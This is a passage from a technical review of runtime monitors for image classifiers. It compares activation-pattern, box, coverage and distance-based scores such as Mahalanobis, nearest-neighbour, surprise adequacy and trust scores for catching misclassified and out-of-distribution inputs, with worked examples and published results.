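The last two columns follow from the published figures. For example, at $\gamma = 0$, flagged errors make up 7.66% × 10.70% = 0.82% of all images. Errors as a whole make up 1.19%, so recall is 0.82 / 1.19 = 69%.

The network makes 119 errors per 10,000 images. The strictest monitor catches 82 of them and discards 684 correct outputs, while the loosest catches 19 and discards 41. The strictest monitor rejects 7.66% of images in total, and rejecting that many at random would catch only about 9 errors, so unseen patterns carry information about errors on familiar inputs.

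Most warnings are still false alarms when the goal is to detect errors. Cheng and colleagues stress that a warning is always genuine, since the stored set contains every pattern that the correctly classified training images produced. But this guarantees only that the pattern is new. Even at $\gamma = 2$, the network was right on 68% of the flagged images. The experiment also did not include a simple threshold on the softmax output for comparison, so it is unclear whether patterns find errors that a confidence score would miss.

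A second network classified German traffic signs into 43 classes. Its monitor covered only the stop sign class and a quarter of the 84 neurons in the monitored layer. Without enlargement, the monitor flagged 32.92% of images, and 10.13% of those were errors. At $\gamma = 3$, it flagged 4.58%, of which 54.54% were errors. These figures are not enough to calculate recall, because the network's published error rate of 3.27% covers all 43 classes, not just the stop sign.

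Later versions change how the monitor stores or defines the patterns. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues describe a method by Olber and colleagues that stores the patterns as arrays on a graphics processor and compares them in parallel, so it needs no decision diagrams. It also sets each on/off threshold from percentiles of the activations instead of always using zero. Another version uses two bits per neuron to distinguish four ranges of values, but the Hamming distance between patterns then no longer has a clear physical meaning. A third, by Yan and colleagues, uses only the neurons whose pre-ReLU values are always positive or always negative for a class, and counts how many leave their usual range.

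### Outside-the-Box

On/off patterns discard how strongly a neuron responds. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, instead record the range of values that each neuron produces. Their monitor, Outside-the-Box, has four steps:

1. For each class, collect the features of the training inputs that the network classifies correctly.
2. Divide these features into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points. Keep adding clusters until one more brings less than a chosen relative improvement, $\tau$, in the sum of squared distances to the cluster centres.
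3. For each cluster, record the minimum $a_i$ and maximum $b_i$ of every feature $i$. The ranges $[a_1, b_1], \dots, [a_d, b_d]$ form a box in $d$ dimensions.
4. In operation, accept an output if the input's features lie inside at least one box for the predicted class.

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, give an example with two features that shows why clustering matters. Six training inputs receive the output "class 1":

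| Features | True class |
|---|---|
| (0.078, 0.062) | 1 |
| (0.222, 0.162) | 1 |
| (0.690, 0.610) | 1 |
| (0.790, 0.710) | 1 |
| (0.289, 0.281) | 2 |
| (0.389, 0.381) | 2 |

A single box around the four correct cases would run from 0.078 to 0.790 in the first feature and from 0.062 to 0.710 in the second, and would contain both errors. Clustering splits the correct cases into a low pair and a high pair, each with its own box, and the errors fall in the gap between the boxes. The monitor would accept a new input with features (0.14, 0.13), which is inside the lower box, and reject one with features (0.58, 0.56), which is outside both.

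A single box doesn't record which neurons were on together, and an on/off pattern doesn't record how large their values were. Suppose two neurons each reach values up to 5 in training but are never on at the same time. If an input turns both on with values of 3, the pattern monitor without enlargement rejects it because the pattern 11 is new, while a single box accepts it because each value is within its range. If an input turns on only the first neuron, but with a value of 50, the box monitor rejects it and the pattern monitor accepts it.

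Checking boxes also takes little compute. On MNIST, Henzinger and colleagues used boxes to check 10,000 images at four layers in 2 seconds, while the pattern monitor took 17 seconds at one layer. The pattern monitor ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons. They also tried octagons, which fit the data more tightly, but boxes at four layers detected more and raised fewer false warnings than octagons at one layer.

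The monitor accepts every output used to build its boxes. Henzinger and colleagues also prove that if the boxes were complete, meaning that no further input from a known class would enlarge them, every rejection would be an error, because an input that belonged to the predicted class would fall inside one of that class's boxes. Finite training sets may leave the boxes far from complete. The traffic-sign data had fewer than 1,000 images per class, so the researchers used coarser clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10% to reduce false warnings. Even complete boxes would not detect errors whose features lie inside them.

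### Novelty or errors?

Henzinger and colleagues present Outside-the-Box as a detector of new classes and describe predicting other failures as a separate, complementary task. They trained networks on some of the classes in a data set and tested them on all the classes. However, their scoring counts any misclassified input whose activations fall outside the boxes as a correct detection, whether or not the input belongs to a new class.

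This can make a large difference. On CIFAR-10, their networks' test accuracy ranged from 71% to 95%, depending on how many classes they had learned. With nine known classes, the test set contains 9,000 images from known classes and 1,000 from the new one. At accuracies in that range, a network would misclassify between 450 and 2,610 of the known-class images, so these errors could outnumber the new-class images. Wu and colleagues note that the original definition of novelty mixes errors on known classes with inputs from new ones.

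Wu and colleagues add a second set of boxes, built around the features of misclassified training inputs. The monitor accepts an output if the input's features lie only in a "correct" box, returns "uncertain" if they lie in both a correct and an incorrect box, and rejects everything else. Frequent "uncertain" results mean either that the boxes are too coarse or that the monitored layer does not separate correctly classified inputs from misclassified ones.

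In tests on 10,000 handwritten digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing, this monitor rarely rejected a digit that the network had read correctly. However, its boxes were too large, so it missed many of the inputs it should have rejected. Smaller clusters reduced the misses, but if the clusters are extremely small, a box may surround a single training image and be useless for anything new. The best cluster size also differed between digits, so one setting for all classes was not ideal.

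The "uncertain" verdict was rare, which the researchers take as a sign that the network separates its correct answers from its mistakes well. But the network classified 99.76% of its 60,000 training images correctly, leaving only about 144 mistakes, or some 14 per digit, for building the second set of boxes. That may be too few to show where most future errors will fall.

### Empty corners

Parts of a box may be far from any training data. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studies the corners, where every feature is close to its minimum or maximum. A box in $d$ dimensions has $2^d$ corners, which is more than a trillion for a layer of 40 neurons. A training set of 60,000 images therefore leaves almost all the corners empty, but the monitor still accepts features that fall in them.

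The researchers found that networks made overconfident predictions for features in corners far from the training data. They then retrained the layers after the monitored one to give low confidence at such corners while keeping the same predictions on the training data. They fed the features directly into the later layers because it is hard to construct natural-looking images that produce them. The experiment therefore did not measure how often real inputs produce such features.

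A box's simple shape helps with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish what a network can and cannot output. Proving something about every possible image is usually too hard. Cheng and colleagues explain in their tutorial that engineers can instead try to prove that no features inside the box lead to an output in a specified unsafe set. The proof involves only the layers after the monitored one. It assumes that the features are inside the box, which the monitor checks during operation.

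Such a proof covers only the outputs that engineers have listed as unsafe. If a wrong output is not on the list, the network can still produce it when the features lie inside the box and the proof holds.

### Object detectors

An object detector outputs the position, size and class of each object it finds, so a single accept-or-reject decision per image is often too coarse. For detectors such as YOLO, which divides an image into a grid and proposes objects for each cell, Cheng and colleagues (2018) suggest monitoring each cell separately. They also used activation patterns to monitor a driving system's front-car selector, a network that receives the lanes and the detected vehicles and picks the vehicle directly ahead. Engineers have since used a box monitor in runway detection, which a later section covers.

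The same principle can work without activations. Cheng and colleagues describe a monitor by Chen and colleagues that divides images into regions and records the attributes of the training objects in each. In operation, it raises an alarm if a detected object has a location or size not in the record. This can expose an implausible detection, such as a pedestrian of a size never seen in that part of the image. Objects that the detector misses can't be checked against the record, so the monitor also compares successive frames to detect objects that disappear or change class.

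### Leaving out misclassified training images

Both the pattern monitor and Outside-the-Box use only correctly classified training inputs. Henzinger and colleagues considered this choice unimportant for detecting new classes, although their experiments suggested that it reduced misses. The choice matters more for detecting errors, because an error monitor should not learn to treat misclassified images as normal.

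In the two-feature example, the two errors lie close to the lower pair of correct cases. If the designer included them and they joined the same cluster, the lower box would stretch from 0.222 to 0.389 in the first feature and from 0.162 to 0.381 in the second. It would then accept both errors and any new input that landed near them.

Guérin and colleagues measured the effect of leaving out the misclassified training images with a box monitor without clustering, using the same 54 runs as in their simulation of a perfect OOD detector. Average recall on errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77. Precision rounded to 0.68 in both cases, although a statistical test detected a slight decrease. The improvement in recall is small but consistent, and it takes almost no extra work because the designer already has the labels.

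In a plot of the CIFAR-10 features reduced to two dimensions, the correctly classified images formed compact groups, while the misclassified ones were often outliers. This may explain why so few images can matter. One outlier can extend a box in several dimensions, so removing a handful can make the box much tighter. The averages over the 54 runs do not show how much of the gain came from errors on in-distribution inputs.

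### Neuron activation coverage

A box treats a value produced by one training image the same as a value produced by thousands. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, instead give each neuron a graded score of the same name (NAC). Motivated by software testing, they reason that a misclassification is more likely when a neuron enters a state that was rare in training.

They first compute the state of each neuron. Let $z_i$ be the neuron's output, $p$ the network's softmax output and $u$ a list that gives every class the same probability. The state is

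$$\hat{z}_i = \sigma\left(z_i \cdot \frac{\partial D_{KL}(u \,\|\, p)}{\partial z_i}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}$$

$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $p$ is from equal probabilities, and its derivative measures how strongly the neuron affects that distance. The function $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, with a steepness set by $\alpha$. If $g_c$ is the logit of class $c$, the expression inside $\sigma$ equals

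$$\sum_c z_i \frac{\partial g_c}{\partial z_i}\,(p_c - u_c)$$

Each term multiplies the neuron's contribution to a logit by the amount by which that class's probability differs from an equal share.

The cat, dog and rabbit classifier from the first section has features 2 and 1. Its softmax output differs from equal probabilities by 0.332 for cat, −0.089 for dog and −0.243 for rabbit. The derivatives are the weights of the final layer, which gives:

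- first feature: 2 × (1 × 0.332 + 0 × −0.089 + 1 × −0.243) ≈ 0.18
- second feature: 1 × (0 × 0.332 + 1 × −0.089 − 2 × −0.243) ≈ 0.40

With $\alpha = 1$, the two states are 0.54 and 0.60.

Next, the researchers run training images through the network and estimate the density $\kappa_i$ of each neuron's states, which is high for common states and low for rare ones. The neuron's coverage is

$$\Phi_i(\hat{z}_i) = \frac{\min(\kappa_i(\hat{z}_i),\, r)}{r}$$

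where $r$ is the density that counts as full coverage. In practice they sort the states into the bins of a histogram and choose how many training images fill a bin. If 50 images fill a bin, a state whose bin contains 200 images has a coverage of 1, one whose bin contains 10 has 0.2, and one whose bin is empty has 0.

The score for a layer is the average over its $N$ neurons:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Phi_i(\hat{z}_i)$$

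A layer of four neurons with coverages of 1, 1, 0.2 and 0 would score 0.55. The monitor adds up the scores of several layers and accepts the input if the total reaches a threshold.

NAC averages over neurons, so it tolerates a few unusual ones, whereas a box monitor rejects an input if a single feature falls outside its range. NAC also uses one histogram per neuron for all classes, rather than comparing an input only with training images of the predicted class. If the network classifies a dog as a cat, the score can therefore be high as long as each neuron's state is common in some class.

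### Confidence inside a coverage score

Because of the factor $p_c - u_c$, the NAC score depends on the network's confidence as well as on how unfamiliar the activations are. If the network gives every class the same probability, these differences are all zero and every neuron's state is 0.5, whatever its output. When training images that the network classifies confidently rarely produce that state, the uncertain input gets a low score.

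Liu and colleagues tested how much each part contributes, using one layer of an ImageNet network:

| Parts of the neuron state | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Neuron output only | 45.70% |
| Confidence term only | 59.39% |
| Neuron output and its effect on the logits | 43.43% |
| All three | 26.89% |

Without the confidence term, the monitor accepted 43.43% of OOD images instead of 26.89%. Much of NAC's success depends on combining coverage with confidence, so its results are not clear evidence for coverage alone.

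### Results on out-of-distribution images

Liu and colleagues compared NAC with 21 other methods, including a distance-based nearest-neighbour monitor, which compares an input with the closest training features. The table gives the FPR95 of NAC and the nearest-neighbour monitor in percent.

| OOD images | NAC, CIFAR-10 | Nearest neighbours, CIFAR-10 | NAC, CIFAR-100 | Nearest neighbours, CIFAR-100 |
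|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 15.14 | 20.05 | 21.97 | 48.58 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 14.33 | 22.60 | 24.39 | 51.75 |
| Textures | 17.03 | 24.06 | 40.65 | 53.56 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 26.73 | 30.38 | 73.57 | 60.70 |
| Average | 18.31 | 24.27 | 40.14 | 53.65 |

NAC had the best average on both benchmarks, but for networks trained on CIFAR-100 it accepted almost three-quarters of the Places365 images. Liu and colleagues suggest that these networks' lower accuracy, 77% against 95% on CIFAR-10, makes their neurons less stable. This cannot be the whole explanation, because NAC gave good results on the digits and house numbers with the same networks.

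NAC's performance also depends on the choice of layers and settings. On CIFAR-100, its average FPR95 was 85.84% with only the last block of layers and 44.92% with the last two blocks. On CIFAR-10, again with only the last block, increasing the steepness $\alpha$ from 100 to 1,000 raised FPR95 from 23.50% to 92.69%. The researchers chose such settings using a validation set of OOD images, which the designer of a deployed monitor may not have.

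Misclassification was the motivation for NAC, but these tests use only OOD labels, so they do not show whether it catches errors on familiar images.

Liu and colleagues also tested calibration, which is how closely a score matches the chance that an output is correct. On in-distribution and OOD images combined, NAC had a lower calibration error than the largest softmax value for all six OOD sets. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, for example, the error fell from 50.62% to 33.04%. This test depends on whether outputs are correct, but the network was right on about 95% of CIFAR-10 images and wrong on every new-class image, so the result may mostly reflect the OOD images.

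A third experiment tested whether coverage predicts errors. Liu and colleagues ranked versions of a network saved during training by how much of each neuron's range the training data covered. They compared this ranking with the versions' accuracy on images in a style absent from training, such as sketches instead of photographs. Averaged over four data sets, coverage correlated better with this accuracy than ordinary validation accuracy did, for all four network designs. The rank correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.41 for one design but only from 0.49 to 0.50 for another. Coverage can thus help to choose a network that makes fewer errors under covariate shift, but this experiment did not test whether it can identify individual wrong outputs.

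## Distance-based monitors: measuring how far an input lies from the training data

A distance-based monitor treats an input's features as the coordinates of a point and measures how far that point lies from the points produced by the training data. A box monitor rejects an input whose features fall outside the training range, but doesn't measure how far outside they fall. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, criticised coverage measures for discarding this distance.

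A monitor can use these distances to compute an absolute or a relative score. The absolute score measures how far the input is from the training data, so it shows whether any training input produced similar features. The relative score compares the distance to the predicted class with the distance to another class, so it shows how clearly the features favour the network's answer.

### One example, two rankings

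Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier has only one feature. Its three training cats have values 0, 2 and 4, and its three training dogs have values 6, 8 and 10. The network labels two new images "cat", one at 5 and one at −4.

| | Image at 5 | Image at −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest cat | 1 | 4 |
| Distance to nearest dog | 1 | 10 |
| Absolute score: distance to nearest training image | 1 | 4 |
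| Relative score: dog distance ÷ cat distance | 1 | 2.5 |

The image at −4 is more suspicious by absolute distance because it is four times as far from its nearest training image as the image at 5 is. Relative distance makes the image at 5 more suspicious because its nearest cat and nearest dog are equally far away, while the image at −4 is 2.5 times as far from the nearest dog as from the nearest cat.

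The classifier's answer for the image at 5 is a likely error. The feature value is ordinary, but an image there is as likely to show a dog as a cat, so either answer would be wrong about half the time. The image at −4 is a likely OOD input, since no training image had a value below 0. "Cat" is the better of the two available answers for it, and may be correct if the picture shows a cat in fog, but is wrong if it shows an aeroplane.

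*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction using two crescent-shaped classes. A score based on ambiguity between the classes assigned low uncertainty to points far outside both crescents. A score based on distance from the predicted class's training data assigned too little uncertainty to points near the boundary between the classes.

### Mahalanobis distance

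The simplest absolute score is the straight-line distance to the nearest class centre, but it does not account for how features vary together. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) are equally far from the centre, and each value is ordinary on its own, but the second combination is very rare.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, instead use the Mahalanobis distance. Their basic method has three steps:

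1. For each class $c$, average the features of its training images to find the class centre $\mu_c$.
2. From the differences between the training features and their class centres, compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes. It records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.
3. For a new input with features $f(x)$, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every centre and keep the smallest.

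The score is the negative of that distance, so familiar inputs score high:

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

In the example with two correlated features, the squared distance is 2.4 for (1.5, 1.5) and 45 for (1.5, −1.5). With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared distance from the centre divided by the variance. The training cats have a centre of 2 and a variance of 8/3, so the result is 3.4 for the image at 5 and 13.5 for the image at −4.

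The method assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, with the same covariance for every class. Lee and colleagues justified this assumption by showing that such a model produces class probabilities of the same form as softmax. They also assigned each test image to the class with the nearest centre in Mahalanobis distance and matched the accuracy of softmax.

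They then tested the score on a CIFAR-10 network, using the SVHN house numbers as OOD data:

| Score | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Largest softmax value | 67.53% |
| ODIN | 13.45% |
| Mahalanobis, last inner layer | 45.49% |
| Mahalanobis with adjusted input | 7.74% |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 8.55% |
| Mahalanobis with both additions | 3.58% |

The basic distance performed better than the largest softmax value but much worse than ODIN. Most of the method's advantage in this test came from two additions. The first changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, which makes in-distribution and OOD images easier to separate. The second combines the scores of several layers, with weights fitted on validation samples.

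### Nearest neighbours

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the Gaussian assumption on a network's features, and the features of every class failed the test. Their monitor does not assume any particular distribution. It divides each feature vector by its length, finds the $k$-th closest training vector and rejects the input if that vector is too far away:

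$$r_k(x) = \|z(x) - z_{(k)}\|, \qquad z(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\|f(x)\|}$$

Here $z_{(k)}$ is the normalised feature vector of the $k$-th nearest training image. For CIFAR-10, the researchers used $k = 50$, which makes the score less dependent on a single odd training image. They set the threshold using only in-distribution data.

On a network trained in the usual way, the method's average FPR95 over five OOD sets was 29.15%, compared with 37.94% for Mahalanobis distance. But Mahalanobis did better on three of the five:

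| OOD images | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 9.24% | 27.97% |
| LSUN | 67.73% | 18.50% |
| iSUN | 6.02% | 24.68% |
| Textures | 23.21% | 26.74% |
| Places365 | 83.50% | 47.84% |

Nearest neighbours performed better on average because Mahalanobis did very poorly on LSUN and Places365, two datasets of scene images. A designer who doesn't know which OOD inputs to expect may prefer nearest neighbours because its performance varies less.

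How the network is trained also affects detection. With contrastive training, which pulls the features of images in the same class together, the average FPR95 of the nearest-neighbour method fell to 11.07%, compared with 16.52% for a Mahalanobis method on the same network.

### Likelihood-based surprise adequacy

Kim and colleagues developed surprise adequacy to help testers choose inputs that differ from the training data. They call the list of activations that an input produces its activation trace, $\alpha(x)$. The likelihood-based version estimates how densely training traces are packed around the new one. It places a small bell-shaped bump $K$ on each of $n$ training traces and averages the heights of the bumps at the new trace:

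$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\big(\alpha(x) - \alpha(x_i)\big), \qquad \mathrm{LSA}(x) = -\log \hat{f}(x)$$

A low density gives a high surprise. For classifiers, the density estimate uses only the training inputs to which the network gave the same label as the new input. With a bump of standard deviation 1 centred on each of the three cats, surprise is 2.5 for the image at 5 and 10.0 for the image at −4.

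A score that uses the predicted class can expose an error on a familiar image. Suppose the network labels an image at 3, between two training cats, as "dog". The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores do not depend on the label, and they rate the image as familiar. Likelihood-based surprise does depend on it, and is 1.8 for "cat" but 6.5 for "dog". An absolute score can catch some in-distribution errors if it measures distance from the predicted class and the image's features do not resemble those of the wrong class.

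### Distance-based surprise and the trust score

The second version of surprise adequacy is a ratio of two distances. Let $x_a$ be the closest training input with the same predicted class as $x$, and let $x_b$ be the training input closest to $x_a$ that has a different predicted class. Then

$$\mathrm{DSA}(x) = \frac{\|\alpha(x)-\alpha(x_a)\|}{\|\alpha(x_a)-\alpha(x_b)\|}$$

An image at −1 and the image at 5 are each 1 away from their nearest cat. The cat nearest to −1 is 6 away from the closest dog, so the image at −1 has a surprise of 1/6, or 0.17. The cat nearest to 5 is only 2 away from the closest dog, so the image at 5 has a surprise of 1/2, or 0.5. The score thus increases near a class boundary.

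However, the second distance is between two training inputs. As a new input moves away from the training data, the first distance grows while the second can stay the same, so distance-based surprise is partly an absolute score.

The trust score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, measures both distances from the new input. It first removes a share of the training points in each class that lie in sparse regions, since these may be outliers. Let $H_c$ be the points that remain in class $c$, $h(x)$ the predicted class and $\tilde{h}(x)$ the closest other class. The score is

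$$\xi(x) = \frac{d(x, H_{\tilde{h}(x)})}{d(x, H_{h(x)})}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the nearest point in a set. A high value supports the prediction, and a value below 1 means that another class is closer than the predicted one. The relative score in the first table is a trust score without the filtering step. For the image at 3 with the label "dog", it would be 1/3.

Very distant inputs get a trust score close to 1, because the gap between the classes becomes small compared with the distance to either one. An input at −100, for example, is 100 from one class and 106 from the other. The score can therefore flag extremely distant inputs, but an input at a moderate distance may look safer than an ordinary one near a boundary.

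### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Despite its name, relative Mahalanobis distance does not compare the predicted class with a rival. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, developed it because ordinary Mahalanobis distance often fails on new classes that resemble the known ones. They investigated a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 images as OOD data by splitting the squared distance into one term per direction in feature space:

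$$\mathrm{MD}(x) = \sum_d \frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d}$$

Here $l_d$ is the input's distance from the class centre along direction $d$, and $\lambda_d$ is the variance in that direction. The OOD images were clearly further away in the 120 directions with the largest variance, but not in the rest, which still contributed a large part of the total. Under the Gaussian assumption, each direction adds 1 on average for an ordinary input, with a variance of 2. If 500 directions carry no useful information, they add about 500, with a standard deviation of 32, and this variation can hide a difference of 10 in the useful directions.

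The fix is to subtract $\mathrm{MD}_0$, the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without class labels:

$$\mathrm{RMD}_c(x) = \mathrm{MD}_c(x) - \mathrm{MD}_0(x)$$

In directions that do not distinguish the classes, the two Gaussians are almost the same and their terms nearly cancel. The monitor then uses the smallest result over all classes. The following AUROC figures are for detecting OOD inputs:

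| Training data and network | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, trained from scratch | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| Genomic sequences, trained from scratch | 0.531 | 0.690 |
| CIFAR-100, pre-trained vision transformer | 0.672 | 0.799 |
| The same transformer after fine-tuning | 0.944 | 0.931 |
| User requests, pre-trained language model | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| The same language model after fine-tuning | 0.979 | 0.976 |

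After fine-tuning (training a pre-trained network further on the task's own data), the advantage disappeared in several tests but remained large for genomic sequences. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes many features that do not help to tell the classes apart.

A more accurate network did not always make Mahalanobis distance better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. As the test accuracy of the genomics network trained from scratch rose from 82.20% to 85.71%, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.66 to 0.53. The AUROC of relative Mahalanobis distance rose with accuracy and then levelled off.

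### How the scores rank the same inputs

The next table lists all the scores for the one-feature example and adds a third image, at −2, which the network also labels "cat". The Mahalanobis rows show distances, so a high value is suspicious in every row except the trust score row.

| Score | Image at 5 | Image at −2 | Image at −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest training image | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Mahalanobis | 3.4 | 6.0 | 13.5 |
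| Likelihood-based surprise | 2.5 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| Trust score (low is suspicious) | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Distance-based surprise | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 3.4 | 1.8 | 6.6 |

The image at 5 is the least suspicious under the first three scores and the most suspicious under the trust score. It falls between the other two under distance-based surprise and relative Mahalanobis. These scores depend on both the distance from the training data and the position of the classes, so the order changes with how far away the OOD input is.

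Real networks can show a similar disagreement. In *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2023) compared how different kinds of surprise ranked the same inputs, including a version based on Mahalanobis distance to the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, the two absolute versions had a rank correlation of 0.85. The correlation between the likelihood-based and distance-based versions was only 0.10 on CIFAR-10, but ranged from 0.75 to 0.86 on three other image data sets. The choice between absolute and relative distance can therefore matter a lot for one network and little for another.

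### Does distance predict errors?

Kim and colleagues (2018) found that their networks were less accurate on more surprising images. They used the ordinary test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, on which the networks had accuracies of 99.31% and 82.27%. They sorted the images by surprise and measured accuracy on growing sets, starting with either the least or the most surprising images. For comparison, they also added images in random order, repeating this 20 times.

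The 2023 study found the same trend on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so surprise is related to errors on in-distribution images. But the study reports these results as accuracy curves, which do not show a monitor's precision or recall at a particular threshold.

Confidence scores appear to be better than surprise at finding misclassified inputs. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, trained 32,200 models and compared methods for ranking misclassified test inputs first. A score computed from the softmax outputs outperformed both surprise and neuron coverage, and the largest softmax value alone did about as well as that score. Surprise is therefore a poor first choice for detecting in-distribution errors, although distance-based scores can still find errors that confidence scores miss.

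Jiang and colleagues compared the trust score with the confidence of neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. On five small data sets with relatively few features, the trust score was better at identifying both correct and incorrect predictions. Its advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate.

The results were weaker for image networks. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the trust score gave little or no improvement over confidence, and the researchers describe the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative. They tried several layers near the output and reduced one of them to 20 dimensions, but neither made much difference.

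Jiang and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that a high or low trust score indicates whether the network agrees with the best possible classifier, which always picks the most probable class. Because that classifier still makes errors when images of two classes look alike, they state that the theorem does not guarantee that the score can predict misclassifications, only that it can reveal unreasonable predictions.

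*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) builds a trust measure that combines the input's similarity to its nearest neighbours in every class with the classifier's output probabilities. The probabilities add confidence information that a purely distance-based trust score leaves out.

### Adversarial and corrupted images

A successful adversarial attack produces an error, and the altered image may also have unusual features. Kim and colleagues (2018) used five attacks to alter the test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each attack, they trained a simple detector on the surprise values of 1,000 original and 1,000 altered images, then tested it on the remaining 9,000 of each. With distance-based surprise over all neurons, AUROC ranged from 0.970 to 0.994 on MNIST and from 0.717 to 0.928 on CIFAR-10. Each detector was trained on examples of the same attack it was tested on, which may not be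 available for a deployed monitor.

Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, tested how much the results depend on chance. They trained the same MNIST network 100 times, with different random starting weights and other randomness in training. They then used surprise to separate original test images from adversarial ones and from images with realistic corruptions, such as changed contrast.

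| Surprise score | Altered images | Mean AUROC | Gap between best and worst network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based | adversarial | 0.971 | 0.023 |
| Likelihood-based | adversarial | 0.924 | 0.081 |
| Distance-based | corrupted | 0.835 | 0.014 |
| Likelihood-based | corrupted | 0.779 | 0.037 |

Likelihood-based surprise had an AUROC between 0.882 and 0.963 on adversarial images, depending on the training run. The width of the kernels in the density estimate also affected the average AUROC and how much it varied between runs. Weiss and colleagues recommend computing likelihood-based surprise on several independently trained networks. A designer who retrains a network should also retest its monitor, even if the network's accuracy has not changed.

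This experiment measured only OOD detection. Every altered image counted as a detection target, even if the network classified it correctly, and misclassified original images did not count as targets. A later section reports how well Mahalanobis distance detects errors.

### Choosing a layer

How well a distance score detects adversarial inputs can depend heavily on the layer and the attack. In the 2018 experiments, likelihood-based surprise at one CIFAR-10 layer detected one variant of an iterative attack with an AUROC of 0.998, but another variant with an AUROC of 0.519, close to chance. On MNIST, the score detected a different attack with an AUROC of 0.996 at an early layer and 0.380 at the last hidden layer. The last figure is below chance because the adversarial images scored as less surprising than the originals.

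Designers often choose the deepest inner layer because its features are closest to the network's decision. But in the 2023 study, this layer gave the best adversarial detection in only 17 of 57 combinations of network, score and attack. Lee and colleagues also found that earlier layers were often better for some OOD sets, so they combined several layers.

Choosing the best layer requires examples of what the monitor should detect. Combining layers reduces the risk of picking a bad one, but the designer still has to set the weights. Lee and colleagues report good results even when they tuned their method without OOD samples.

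### Cost

Mahalanobis distance needs only the class centres and the covariance matrix during operation, so the cost per input does not grow with the training set. Nearest-neighbour, likelihood-based and distance-based surprise scores compare the input with stored training features. Kim and colleagues measured the total time on CIFAR-10 in 2023, including preparation, with either all of the training data or a random tenth of it:

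| Surprise score | All training data | One tenth | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-based | 88.5 s | 16.9 s | 0.95 |
| Distance-based | 432.2 s | 42.0 s | 0.80 |
| Mahalanobis | 25.6 s | 10.1 s | 0.98 |

Sampling works less well when each class has few images. On CIFAR-100, the correlation for the Mahalanobis version fell to 0.64, and the likelihood-based version failed altogether. This is probably because a tenth of that training set contains only about 50 images per class, which is too few to estimate a full covariance matrix for each class across the monitored layer's 64 neurons.

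More efficient software can also greatly reduce running time. Weiss and colleagues cut the time for distance-based surprise on 10,000 MNIST images from 2 minutes 12 seconds to 4 seconds on a desktop computer, or about 0.4 milliseconds per image, excluding one-time preparation. But processing many inputs in parallel can require a lot of memory. Weiss and Tonella calculated a worst case of 98.3 GB for a layer with 1,600 activations and 60,000 training images. For nearest neighbours, Sun and colleagues point to approximate search software that takes milliseconds even with billions of stored images.

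### Refinements from 2025 and 2026

*Mahalanobis++* (2025) shows that the Mahalanobis score can depend strongly on the length of the feature vector, so a monitor may accept OOD inputs with short vectors. Dividing each vector by its length reduces this dependence and brings the features closer to the Gaussian distribution that the method assumes. With this change, Mahalanobis distance outperformed nearest neighbours in every case the paper considers. Sun and colleagues had normalised the features for their own nearest-neighbour method, so part of the advantage they found over Mahalanobis distance may have come from normalisation.

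*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix dynamically instead of keeping it fixed. This improved detection with both ordinary and relative Mahalanobis distance on OOD images from new classes similar to the known ones.

Other work combines absolute and relative distance. The 2026 method by Li and colleagues, the researchers who used the crescent example, estimates the density of each class around a new input from the distance $r_c$ to one of its neighbours in that class:

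$$\hat{f}(z \mid c) = \frac{\eta}{V_d \, r_c(z)^d}$$

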